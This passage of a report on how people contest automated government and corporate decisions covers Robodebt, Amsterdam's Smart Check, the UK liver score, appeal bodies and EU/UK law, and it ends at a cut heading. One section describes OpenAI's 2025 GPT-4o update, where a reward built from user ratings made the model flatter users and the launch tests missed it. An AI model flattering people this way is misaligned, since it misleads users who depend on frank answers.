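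The department's position was partly reasonable. One tribunal member's ruling did not bind the next, more than a hundred decisions had gone the other way, and a government agency can't rewrite a national policy every time it loses a case. But the second tier existed to settle such disagreements. Officials could have appealed if they thought Carney was wrong, and they should have stopped averaging if they thought he was right. They did neither. They also did not mention his ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although government lawyers have a duty to be candid in litigation.

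Other ways of finding the problem failed too. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system counted some income twice, and that staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already sent in. Officials called these claims incorrect, even though the department had introduced a manual check to deal with some of the same problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry early that year, but Social Services concealed the 2014 legal advice and presented the scheme as lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by misleading the Ombudsman, but referred nobody for prosecution.

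Several people took their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. The Commission found that these deaths may have prompted reviews of their individual cases but did not lead either department to review the scheme itself.

In November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government ended the scheme in June 2020 and repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people. Repayments, cancelled debts and a further settlement in 2025 total about $2.3 billion.

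### Reforms after the Royal Commission

The Australian Government accepted all the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Parliament replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, and the law that created it directly addresses several of the failures.

| Failure in Robodebt | Reform | What the reform depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First-tier rulings were not published | The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications | Its president considering a decision significant |
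| Rulings did not affect later cases | A senior panel can issue guidance that other members must take into account in similar cases | The president referring a case to the panel |
| The department stayed away from Carney's hearing | The tribunal can order an agency to attend | The tribunal using this power |
| Nobody reported the pattern | Tribunal leaders must look for systemic problems, and the president must inform ministers and agencies | Enough cases reaching the tribunal |
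| No independent body examined the scheme | A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems | Continued funding |

An earlier version of the Council existed in law, but the government defunded it in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was starting. Kyrou thinks a working Council would probably have made strong public recommendations to end the scheme.

Kyrou also describes what should have happened if the new rules had applied in 2017. A senior member would have reported Carney's ruling to the president, who would have sent the next case about averaging to the panel. The department would have had to attend, and the panel's decision would have been published. Kyrou is confident that the reforms together would stop another Robodebt, but he acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel decision. For instance, an agency might cancel the debt in the chosen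 case, leaving the panel with nothing to decide, and then do the same in the next case the president found.

Carney is less confident. In his December 2025 lecture, he compares relying on individual appeals to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's pop gun. He says the reforms have rebuilt the routes for individual complaints to a high standard, and that departments can no longer hide adverse rulings. A 2025 law also requires public servants to help the Ombudsman's investigations, which might have exposed the 2014 advice. But the tribunal can only report problems that people bring to it.

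He is partly right. Robodebt used an unlawful method, which a tribunal member could identify from one case. A subtler fault, such as a model that wrongly flags carers more often than others, may be visible only across hundreds of appeals. The betting test for the benefits office needed about 590 appeals. Over six years, the tribunal made about 545 decisions on averaging. Even if all of them had been about such a model, the tribunal might not have had enough evidence.

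Carney gives no figures for how often the new tribunal has published significant decisions, used its panel or reported systemic problems, so it's hard to know whether the powers work in practice. The government has not put in place the legal framework for automated decisions that the Commission recommended, with published algorithms and a body to audit them. It consulted on a framework in November 2024 but had proposed no legislation by the time of the lecture, and its consultation paper left out enforcement. The algorithm that decides how much help an unemployed person gets was still secret. According to BTW Media, the government's March 2026 progress update still listed work on the framework and on auditing as ongoing.

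### A penalty system that kept running in public

Secrecy explains much of why Robodebt kept running, but another Australian system has continued even after official reports openly described its faults. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. Private companies under government contract supervise many of these people and trigger penalties through a shared computer system. After a first breach, the government usually suspends the person's payment, then pays it back once they comply. Repeated breaches lead to demerit points and eventually payment cuts.

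In one three-month period, 641,135 people had to meet these obligations, and the system suspended payments to 194,670 of them, or 30%. The Ombudsman pointed out in August 2025 that even a short suspension can be catastrophic for someone with too little money for food and rent. A manager looking at final penalties might still think the system was lenient, because only about 50 people a quarter lost their payments permanently.

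The Ombudsman also found that the system was operating unlawfully. Parliament had replaced a mandatory penalty with one that required officials to consider each person's circumstances, but nobody had updated the software. The consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that any part of the system was lawful. Carney cites an estimate that about 310,000 people risked losing their payments because the software counted a 28-day deadline from the missed contact instead of from the first notice about it.

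In December 2025, the Ombudsman reported that officials had overturned a high proportion of the companies' decisions. Newly disclosed information was the reason for 61% of the reversals that concerned people's obligations. Some people may have held back a good excuse, but the companies' records were minimal and generic, which suggests that staff often hadn't asked for one. Many people did not know why they had been penalized or how to object. They also could not formally appeal a suspension or demerit point, because the law doesn't treat these as final decisions.

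Carney says the government hasn't switched the system off partly because breaking its long contracts with the companies would be expensive and would make other businesses wary of government work. Both main parties have also supported such penalties for three decades. He thinks the only realistic course is to repair the system over two years or more while it runs, though he accepts that welfare groups and other academics find this intolerable.

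Carney mentions that the government suspended the framework for a time during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could presumably do so again, or stop only the payment suspensions, while engineers fix the software. The contracts make withdrawal difficult, but they are a weaker reason to refuse a pause.

Carney also reports that the researcher Jacob Priergaard compared Australia's response with that of the Netherlands. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an algorithm treated dual or foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Priergaard describes remorse and a determination to reform in the Netherlands, and an underwhelming response in Australia. He suggests that the Dutch affair affected families across society, while Robodebt mainly hurt unemployed people, whom many Australians look down on. This is plausible, but a system that singled out people by nationality did not put all families at equal risk.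 The two countries also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that public sympathy explains their different responses.

### Changing the law instead of correcting the cases

A government that loses an appeal can also change the law to make its past decisions valid. From 2004 to 2020, Centrelink often had to decide how to divide a person's wages between two benefit periods. Payslips usually did not show which days the wages were for, so Centrelink guessed, which could lead to a small overpayment or underpayment. In 2024 the tribunal ruled that this practice was unlawful, and the full Federal Court agreed in 2025 for different reasons.

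The government responded with a $286 million package that retrospectively validated the old practice and offered those affected up to $600 each. Officials argued that they could not recalculate each case because the daily records did not exist. Centrelink could have required employers to provide them but chose not to, apparently because of the cost and the strain on relations with employers.

New appeals would not have helped most people. If someone questions a payment more than 13 weeks after learning of it, a decision in her favour affects only later payments. She could prove that Centrelink had underpaid her in 2012 and still receive nothing for it. The government could have cancelled all the debts, but rejected this as unfair to people with other kinds of debt. The Ombudsman thought this argument very weak because the overpayments were entirely the government's fault.

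Nobody seems to have set up this practice to recover money or hidden a ruling against it, as happened with Robodebt. Paying a rough sum quickly also has some merit when exact answers would take years. But the government chose the sum, and it bears little relation to what any particular person lost. When Carney gave his lecture, the High Court had agreed to hear an appeal in the case but had not yet decided it.

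### Six ways organisations resist

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, published in mid-2026, looks for patterns in how organisations respond to such challenges. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", which produced 296 results, and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing new, which left 43.

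*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* identifies six kinds of resistance, all of which occurred in the Robodebt case. One researcher coded all the paper's cases using news reports, official statements and court documents, and two others each checked half. They disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because they had found more evidence, and settled these by discussion.

| Kind of resistance | Example in the study | Similar conduct in Robodebt |
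|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada claimed its chatbot was a separate legal entity | Officials said averaging was used only when people had failed to provide information |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people got more hours of care, when nearly half had lost many | Officials dismissed a worker's warnings as incorrect |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | The department left contact details off its letters |
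| Defending the algorithm | Arkansas officials called theirs more objective than human assessors | Officials called averaged income the best available evidence |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability budgets was a trade secret | Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted a wider audit | The department accepted the loss of single debts and kept averaging |

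The last kind matters most for appeals, because an organisation can use it while appearing to respect them. Everyone who won at the tribunal had their debt cancelled, so the appeal system appeared to work.

The study relies on public sources, so it records what organisations said and did publicly and can miss private resistance. For years, the most effective resistance in Robodebt was a private decision not to appeal, which became known only when a public inquiry obtained the emails. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot see internal responses and that their cases are likely to be high-profile. Since they also chose cases for variety, the results cannot show how common each kind of resistance is.

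The categories also don't distinguish an organisation that is evading blame from one that is right. A company that truthfully says its software did no harm would be coded as denying harm. According to the study, blaming a human operator may sometimes be valid. It cites the Detroit police chief, who blamed poor investigative work for the false accusation of a pregnant woman after a faulty facial recognition match. The police may well have investigated badly, but the software had still picked out the wrong person. Judging a defence like this requires examining the facts of the case, just as someone should have examined the department's claim that averaging was the best evidence it had.

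The study is more useful for showing how resistance changes over time. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with disabilities challenged cuts that Idaho had made using a secret formula. When the state refused to reveal how the formula worked, they argued instead that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. That argument succeeded, with help from a coalition of supporters, and in 2017 they won an order to replace the system. But they had no quick way to enforce it, and neither strong evidence nor a large coalition could make up for that. Fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho still had not fully replaced the system. The researchers therefore advise people who challenge such systems to plan for a separate campaign after they win.

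## When have complaints and appeals changed or stopped an optimized system?

Some organisations have changed course much faster than Idaho did. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o four days after it started releasing it, although ChatGPT's users had no formal way to appeal.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

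An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

- frank reply: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Training favours the flattering reply once *w* exceeds one third. If two changes each raise *w* from 0 to 0.2, engineers who test them separately will see a frank model both times. Together, the changes raise *w* to 0.4, and training favours the flattering reply.

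OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and these ratings were now also part of the training reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings increases the flattery and also improves the test result.

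Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the metrics over their impressions and launched the model because users had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had been watching usage data and other internal signals as well as user feedback, so the complaints alone may not have led to the rollback. But in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked the people who spoke up.

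OpenAI then promised to change how it decides on launches:

- It will treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.
- It will test for sycophancy before launch and improve its other evaluations.
- It will give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.
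- It will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because under that rule the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. It is also the hardest to check, because a launch that a company blocks internally normally leaves no public trace, and OpenAI did not promise to publish such decisions or let an outside body review them. The best evidence that the rule works would be OpenAI publicly delaying a launch because of testers' doubts even though its metrics looked good.

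OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might correct for replies that please people only briefly, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy.

Public complaint worked here because the fault was obvious and affected many people at once. It would work less well if ChatGPT told a user he could stop taking his medication and he was glad to hear it. He might give the reply a thumbs-up, and the relative who later has to look after him may never see the conversation. Rare faults can also go unnoticed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would hurt 5,000 people a week.

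### How organisations come to abandon harmful systems

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version and needed nobody else's permission. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues found in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) that such circumstances affect how long a harmful system lasts. They define abandonment as a decision by those who control a system to stop designing, developing or using it because of its actual or potential harms.

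The researchers searched three AI incident databases, earlier research and the web, and asked activists and other researchers for cases. They chose 40 campaigns against particular systems, 16 of them outside the United States, aiming to cover many fields and requiring enough public documents to reconstruct events. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study. The researchers built a timeline for each case and found that events fell into six phases, which could repeat, overlap or be missing.

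| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that a system exists or does harm | Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for over a year before a report revealed it |
| Diagnosis | Critics gather evidence | Nurses in Missouri filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate the effects of a proposed formula for home care |
| Dissemination | Critics reach a wider audience | British students protested against exam grades set by an algorithm |
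| Dialogue | The organisation responds | An official at a US eating disorder charity accused a critic of its chatbot of lying, then retracted the claim |
| Decision | Somebody repairs, keeps or abandons the system | Oregon stopped using a tool for screening child welfare calls |
| Death | The organisation deals with what the system leaves behind | UK exam boards replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments |

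Consumer products were stopped faster than systems that governments and other organisations use to judge people, partly because consumers know they are using a product and can stop. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to drop than systems that other work depends on. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for care, officials had to find another way to allocate it. GPT-4o was a consumer product with a replacement ready, so its case is a poor guide to what will happen at a benefits office.

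Most organisations that abandoned a system did so without an order from a court or regulator. Legal orders took years and a lot of work. Lawyers for the disabled people in the Idaho case spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. Publicity was often quicker. Oregon announced it would end its screening tool, a pilot in its fourth year, two weeks after an Associated Press story, which had also led a US senator to question the department.

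Private conversations seemed less effective. A user's post about Zoom's virtual backgrounds working badly for people with darker skin went viral, and the company invited him to a call. He left convinced that it was serious about fixing the problem, but nobody else learned what it had committed to do.

Most of the organisations did not reconsider decisions they had already made with their systems. As far as Johnson and colleagues know, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and Oregon did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. Compensation was rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in the same position. Suppliers can sell an abandoned system elsewhere. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, the company changed its name to Geolitica and kept customers in other cities.

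These patterns come from a close reading of news reports and other public documents. An organisation may have dropped a system because it cost too much or worried investors, and then cited the harm as the reason. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest interviewing the people who made the decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam asked people on welfare about its model before using it on anyone. Caseworkers send suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to select applications for investigation in place of caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare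 AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Objections came through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the model to the council in autumn 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The council had three objections, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. It considered treating age and similar facts as signs of fraud discriminatory. It thought that processing so much personal data to catch a few irregular applications was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it saw too little transparency and democratic control.

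The city removed age and other variables from the model and carried on. This addressed part of the first objection but not the second, because the model still processed every applicant's data.

The first test, in May 2022, showed that the council was right to worry about discrimination. The city gave the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. The results for the first version depend on what counts as unfair.

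| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row is the product of the other two (for Dutch applicants, 0.346 × 0.396 ≈ 0.137). The city chose it as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by that measure, but Dutch applicants were worse off by the third row, because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. Such conflicts between measures are common when groups have different underlying rates.

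Engineers then reweighted the training data, which nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the model was already wrongly flagging full-time parents disproportionately often, and that disparity grew.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The city's research platform describes the same pilot more favourably. It says that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

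Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after the Participation Council's advice. He said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to be heavily biased. The city council later agreed with his decision.

The council deserves some of the credit. It named variables that the city then removed, and it had warned about discrimination, which the alderman gave as his reason for ending the project. But he acted on the pilot's results, and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended ending the project earlier that month. The project's manager said the team went ahead with the pilot because the reweighted model seemed fair. If the model had also seemed fair in the pilot, the city would probably have kept it, despite the council's argument that it was disproportionate.

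When the city stopped using the model, it went back to caseworkers, whom its own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that going back was also a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replies that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. Both have a point, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on bias among caseworkers. The model's excess of flags might also have been easy to fix, since Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low, though it could not explain the reversed bias so simply.

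The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The formal decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check. The city has since created a new advisory council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of the council's maximum of twelve seats for clients or representatives of their organisations.

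The public record of the model is less complete. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff. A council in another city that consulted the register would not learn why Amsterdam stopped using the model.

### The UK liver score and younger patients

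Amsterdam could return to its old process, but a health service cannot stop allocating livers while it corrects a score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the UK used to offer livers to hospitals by region, and doctors there chose among their patients by need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who have died of a brain injury. For most adults, a computer now calculates a *transplant benefit score* and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

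NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The British Liver Trust explains that the service considered prioritising the sickest patients or those who would live longest after a transplant, but chose those who would gain most from one. Like LYFT, the proposed American kidney score, the transplant benefit score compares expected survival with and without a transplant, but it counts only the next five years because its designers lacked longer-term data. In an invented example, the five-year cut-off reverses the ranking of two patients.

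| Patient | Years expected with a transplant | Years expected without | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

The 30-year-old would gain three times as much, but the score puts the 65-year-old first.

Researchers modelled the real score with data from patients assessed in Edinburgh. For patients aged 60 or over, median predicted survival was 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. The calculation stops at 1,825 days, so predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same for both groups, and the ranking depends mainly on how soon each patient is predicted to die without one. Yet the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

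A reasonable defence of the score is that someone who will die within a year can't wait, while a younger patient may get the next liver. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, and fewer people died soon after joining the list. The longer-term results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the period, died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

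None of these figures measures what happens to patients who survive a long wait. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient organisations, includes accounts from people with liver disease who could not work, sleep or look after themselves while they waited. One waited over three years, and another had secretly planned to end their life if things got worse. The organisations asked the service to count quality of life, look beyond five years and publish the calculation in a form patients could understand.

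Patients have had no process for appealing their priority, though a national panel hears appeals over access to transplantation. Complaints about the score therefore went to a committee of liver doctors that monitors the scheme, and later to a formal review that surveyed patients. The doctors had some success. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. But the charity PSC Support complained in *NLOS*, its response to the review's draft report in September 2025, that the service had left some agreed adjustments undone for more than five years.

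The draft recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. It also proposed a process for appealing priority and a calculator to show people their scores. PSC Support considers the calculator essential because patients who can't see or understand their score have little basis for an appeal.

This would change the target, in the sense used for the benefits office, and could either help younger patients or leave them waiting. A rule that puts the sickest first usually favors those closest to death, who may not include someone with unbearable itching. PSC Support therefore accepts a needs-based score only if it counts other kinds of suffering, but no validated tool yet measures quality of life for this purpose. Until the new scheme is shown to be fair, the charity wants hospitals to keep choosing who receives livers from donors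 whose hearts have stopped. Doctors have used that freedom to help some PSC patients whom the score disadvantages.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and work would move on to implementation, more than seven years after the scheme began. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, had co-written published criticism of how the score treats age. Patients supplied evidence about waiting that the doctors' models lacked, but they also had allies in the profession who could test the score and publish the results.

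### Appeals as feedback to American disability judges

The Social Security Appeals Council in the United States uses appeals to review and correct disability rulings made by administrative law judges rather than by a model. The Social Security Administration had asked these judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year to reduce a large backlog, but that target doesn't measure whether the decisions are right.

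In *A Government Success Story* (2015), Gerald Ray, a council official, and the law professor Jeffrey Lubbers describe how the council began to record appeals as data. Staff had written their reasons for sending a case back in ordinary prose, which was hard to count. The council had them use a standard form instead, and could then see which errors recurred. One common error was failing to explain how much weight the judge gave the opinion of the claimant's own doctor. The agency used the results to plan training and gave judges a tool that showed them why the council had returned their cases.

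This addresses one of Mashaw's complaints, that the official who made a mistake may never hear about it. The invented benefits office would need similar records to see the pattern in its carers' appeals.

People who win their claims have no reason to appeal, so appeals alone would mostly reveal wrongful refusals. The council also reviewed a random sample of approvals that nobody had challenged. But neither set includes people who were wrongly refused and gave up before reaching the council. The council's work also didn't change the target for decisions. If judges make mistakes because they have too little time for each file, training can only partly prevent them. Since Ray helped run the programme, an independent evaluation would be better evidence that it improved decisions.

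### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board to review a small selection of its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process. Meta has committed to following the Board's ruling on a particular post unless that would break the law. When the Board recommends a change to rules or software, Meta has to respond publicly but can refuse to make the change.

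One of the Oversight Board's first cases led Meta to change its moderation software. In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed this to raise awareness of the disease. After the Board selected the case, the company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway in January 2021. It recommended that the company improve how its software recognises text in images, because the post had "breast cancer" written across the top in Portuguese. Meta later improved the software so that it sent more such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them.

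The Board could do this because it chooses its own cases and can look beyond the disputed post. But it takes only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, so most people who are wronged in the same way depend on Meta accepting a recommendation. The percentage of recommendations Meta carries out would be a poor measure of how much changes for them, because rewording a help page counts as much as retraining a model. Meta can also change its rules without the Board. In January 2025 it relaxed its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and the Board later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

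### What the cases have in common, and how often appeals succeed

| Case | Main evidence | Who could stop or change the system | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | User feedback, after testers' doubts | OpenAI | Four days from the start of release | Return to the previous version |
| Smart Check | Recipients' objections, then a pilot | The alderman and city council | 20 months from the council's advice | Withdrawal, and a return to caseworkers |
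| UK liver score | Doctors' modelling and patients' accounts | NHS Blood and Transplant | Over five years for some agreed changes | Small corrections, then a redesign |
| US disability claims | Coded reasons for returning cases | The Social Security Administration | Gradual | Feedback and training for judges |
| Instagram breast cancer post | One user's appeal | Meta | Three months to a ruling, longer for the software | Better detection and more human review |

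In every case, the organisation that ran the system decided whether to change it. Affected people supplied evidence and sometimes embarrassed the organisation, but they could not order a change. How long a change took seems to have depended less on the strength of the evidence than on what would replace the system. OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, whereas the transplant service needed a new score, new software and agreement among hospitals.

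It is hard to say what would have happened without the complaints. OpenAI might have noticed the flattery in its own data a week later. The Amsterdam pilot might have failed in the same way even if no recipient had seen the plans. Boston's school timetable is a clearer case of public protest stopping a plan, because the district had already approved it and there was no failed trial to explain the reversal.

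These examples also can't show how often appeals succeed, because they were included only if something changed. The 40 campaigns in *The Fall of an Algorithm* include failures, but the 24 that ended in abandonment don't establish a general success rate of 60%. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases, and complaints that an organisation quietly ignores rarely leave many documents. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one of its users had dropped it, so PredPol counts even though dozens of American cities had contracts for it.

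A collection of 24 successes and 16 failures doesn't show how often complaints about automated systems succeed. If 1,000 groups had complained, researchers could have assembled that collection whether 30 or 900 of them had succeeded. To estimate the success rate, someone would have to list the systems in use first, record every appeal and complaint about them, and follow each appeal and complaint for several years, including those that nobody answered.

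## What do laws and standards require as of December 2026?

Most of the rules below require organisations to hear appeals against at least some decisions. A law can also require someone to examine the system when appeals accumulate. Only the EU's directive on platform work clearly links appeals to such an examination, by requiring a company to consider changing its software after a decision that infringed a worker's rights.

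In the table, a real case review means that somebody who can change the decision considers what the person brings.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Real case review? | System review when cases accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force | Yes, for fully automated decisions with serious effects | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force | Yes, where no human was meaningfully involved | No |
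| AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 (EU) | Due to apply from August 2026, but related duties start in December 2027 | No, only an explanation and a complaint to a regulator | Partly, through monitoring from December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 (EU) | In force | Yes, plus an outside body whose rulings don't bind the platform | Partly, through yearly risk assessments at the largest platforms |
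| Platform Work Directive (EU) | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No |
| California automated decision rules | Start 1 January 2027 | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Partly, through risk assessments |
| California SB 947 | Starts 1 July 2027 | No, a human checks the decision beforehand | No |
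| US federal guidance for agencies | In force | Yes, where appropriate | Partly, through monitoring |
| NIST MEASURE 3.3 | Voluntary | Asks for an appeal process | Asks for appeals to count in evaluation |
| UN Guiding Principle 31(g) | Voluntary | Applies to existing complaint procedures | Asks organisations to learn from complaints |

### The European right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point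 of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards, so a carer's rights against a public benefits office depend partly on her country's benefits law.

Courts have narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seemed to give organisations. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused a German woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. That year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

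According to a comparison of European and American rules published on Mondaq, a reviewer who always follows the system's recommendation may look like a rubber stamp. If the benefits office's caseworkers approved every suspension the model proposed, the office would struggle to argue that Article 22 didn't apply. But if a caseworker properly considered each file before suspending the payment, the decision would fall outside the article, even though she had never seen the carer's payslips. The carer would then need an ordinary appeal under benefits law.

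In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice also ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, partly so that she could contest the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Huang and Grote would object that such an explanation often helps people with recourse more than with an appeal. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

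In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a consultation draft on the right to an explanation. According to Mondaq, the draft suggests that organisations may find it practically impossible to comply if they use an opaque language model to make decisions covered by that right.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

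Article 22 doesn't require an organisation to look beyond the person who complained. The GDPR does require an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and a review when the risk changes. An office that found 80 wrongly flagged carers could well conclude that the risk had changed, but the GDPR doesn't set a number of successful challenges that would oblige it to. The regulator can ban the processing altogether, so a complaint to the regulator may achieve more than an appeal to the office.

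The UK loosened its version in February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let organisations make most significant decisions automatically without fitting them into one of the three exceptions. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If a decision had no meaningful human involvement, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights in individual cases are much the same as in the EU, and the new articles don't require organisations to study the challenges as a group.

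### The AI Act's explanation and complaint

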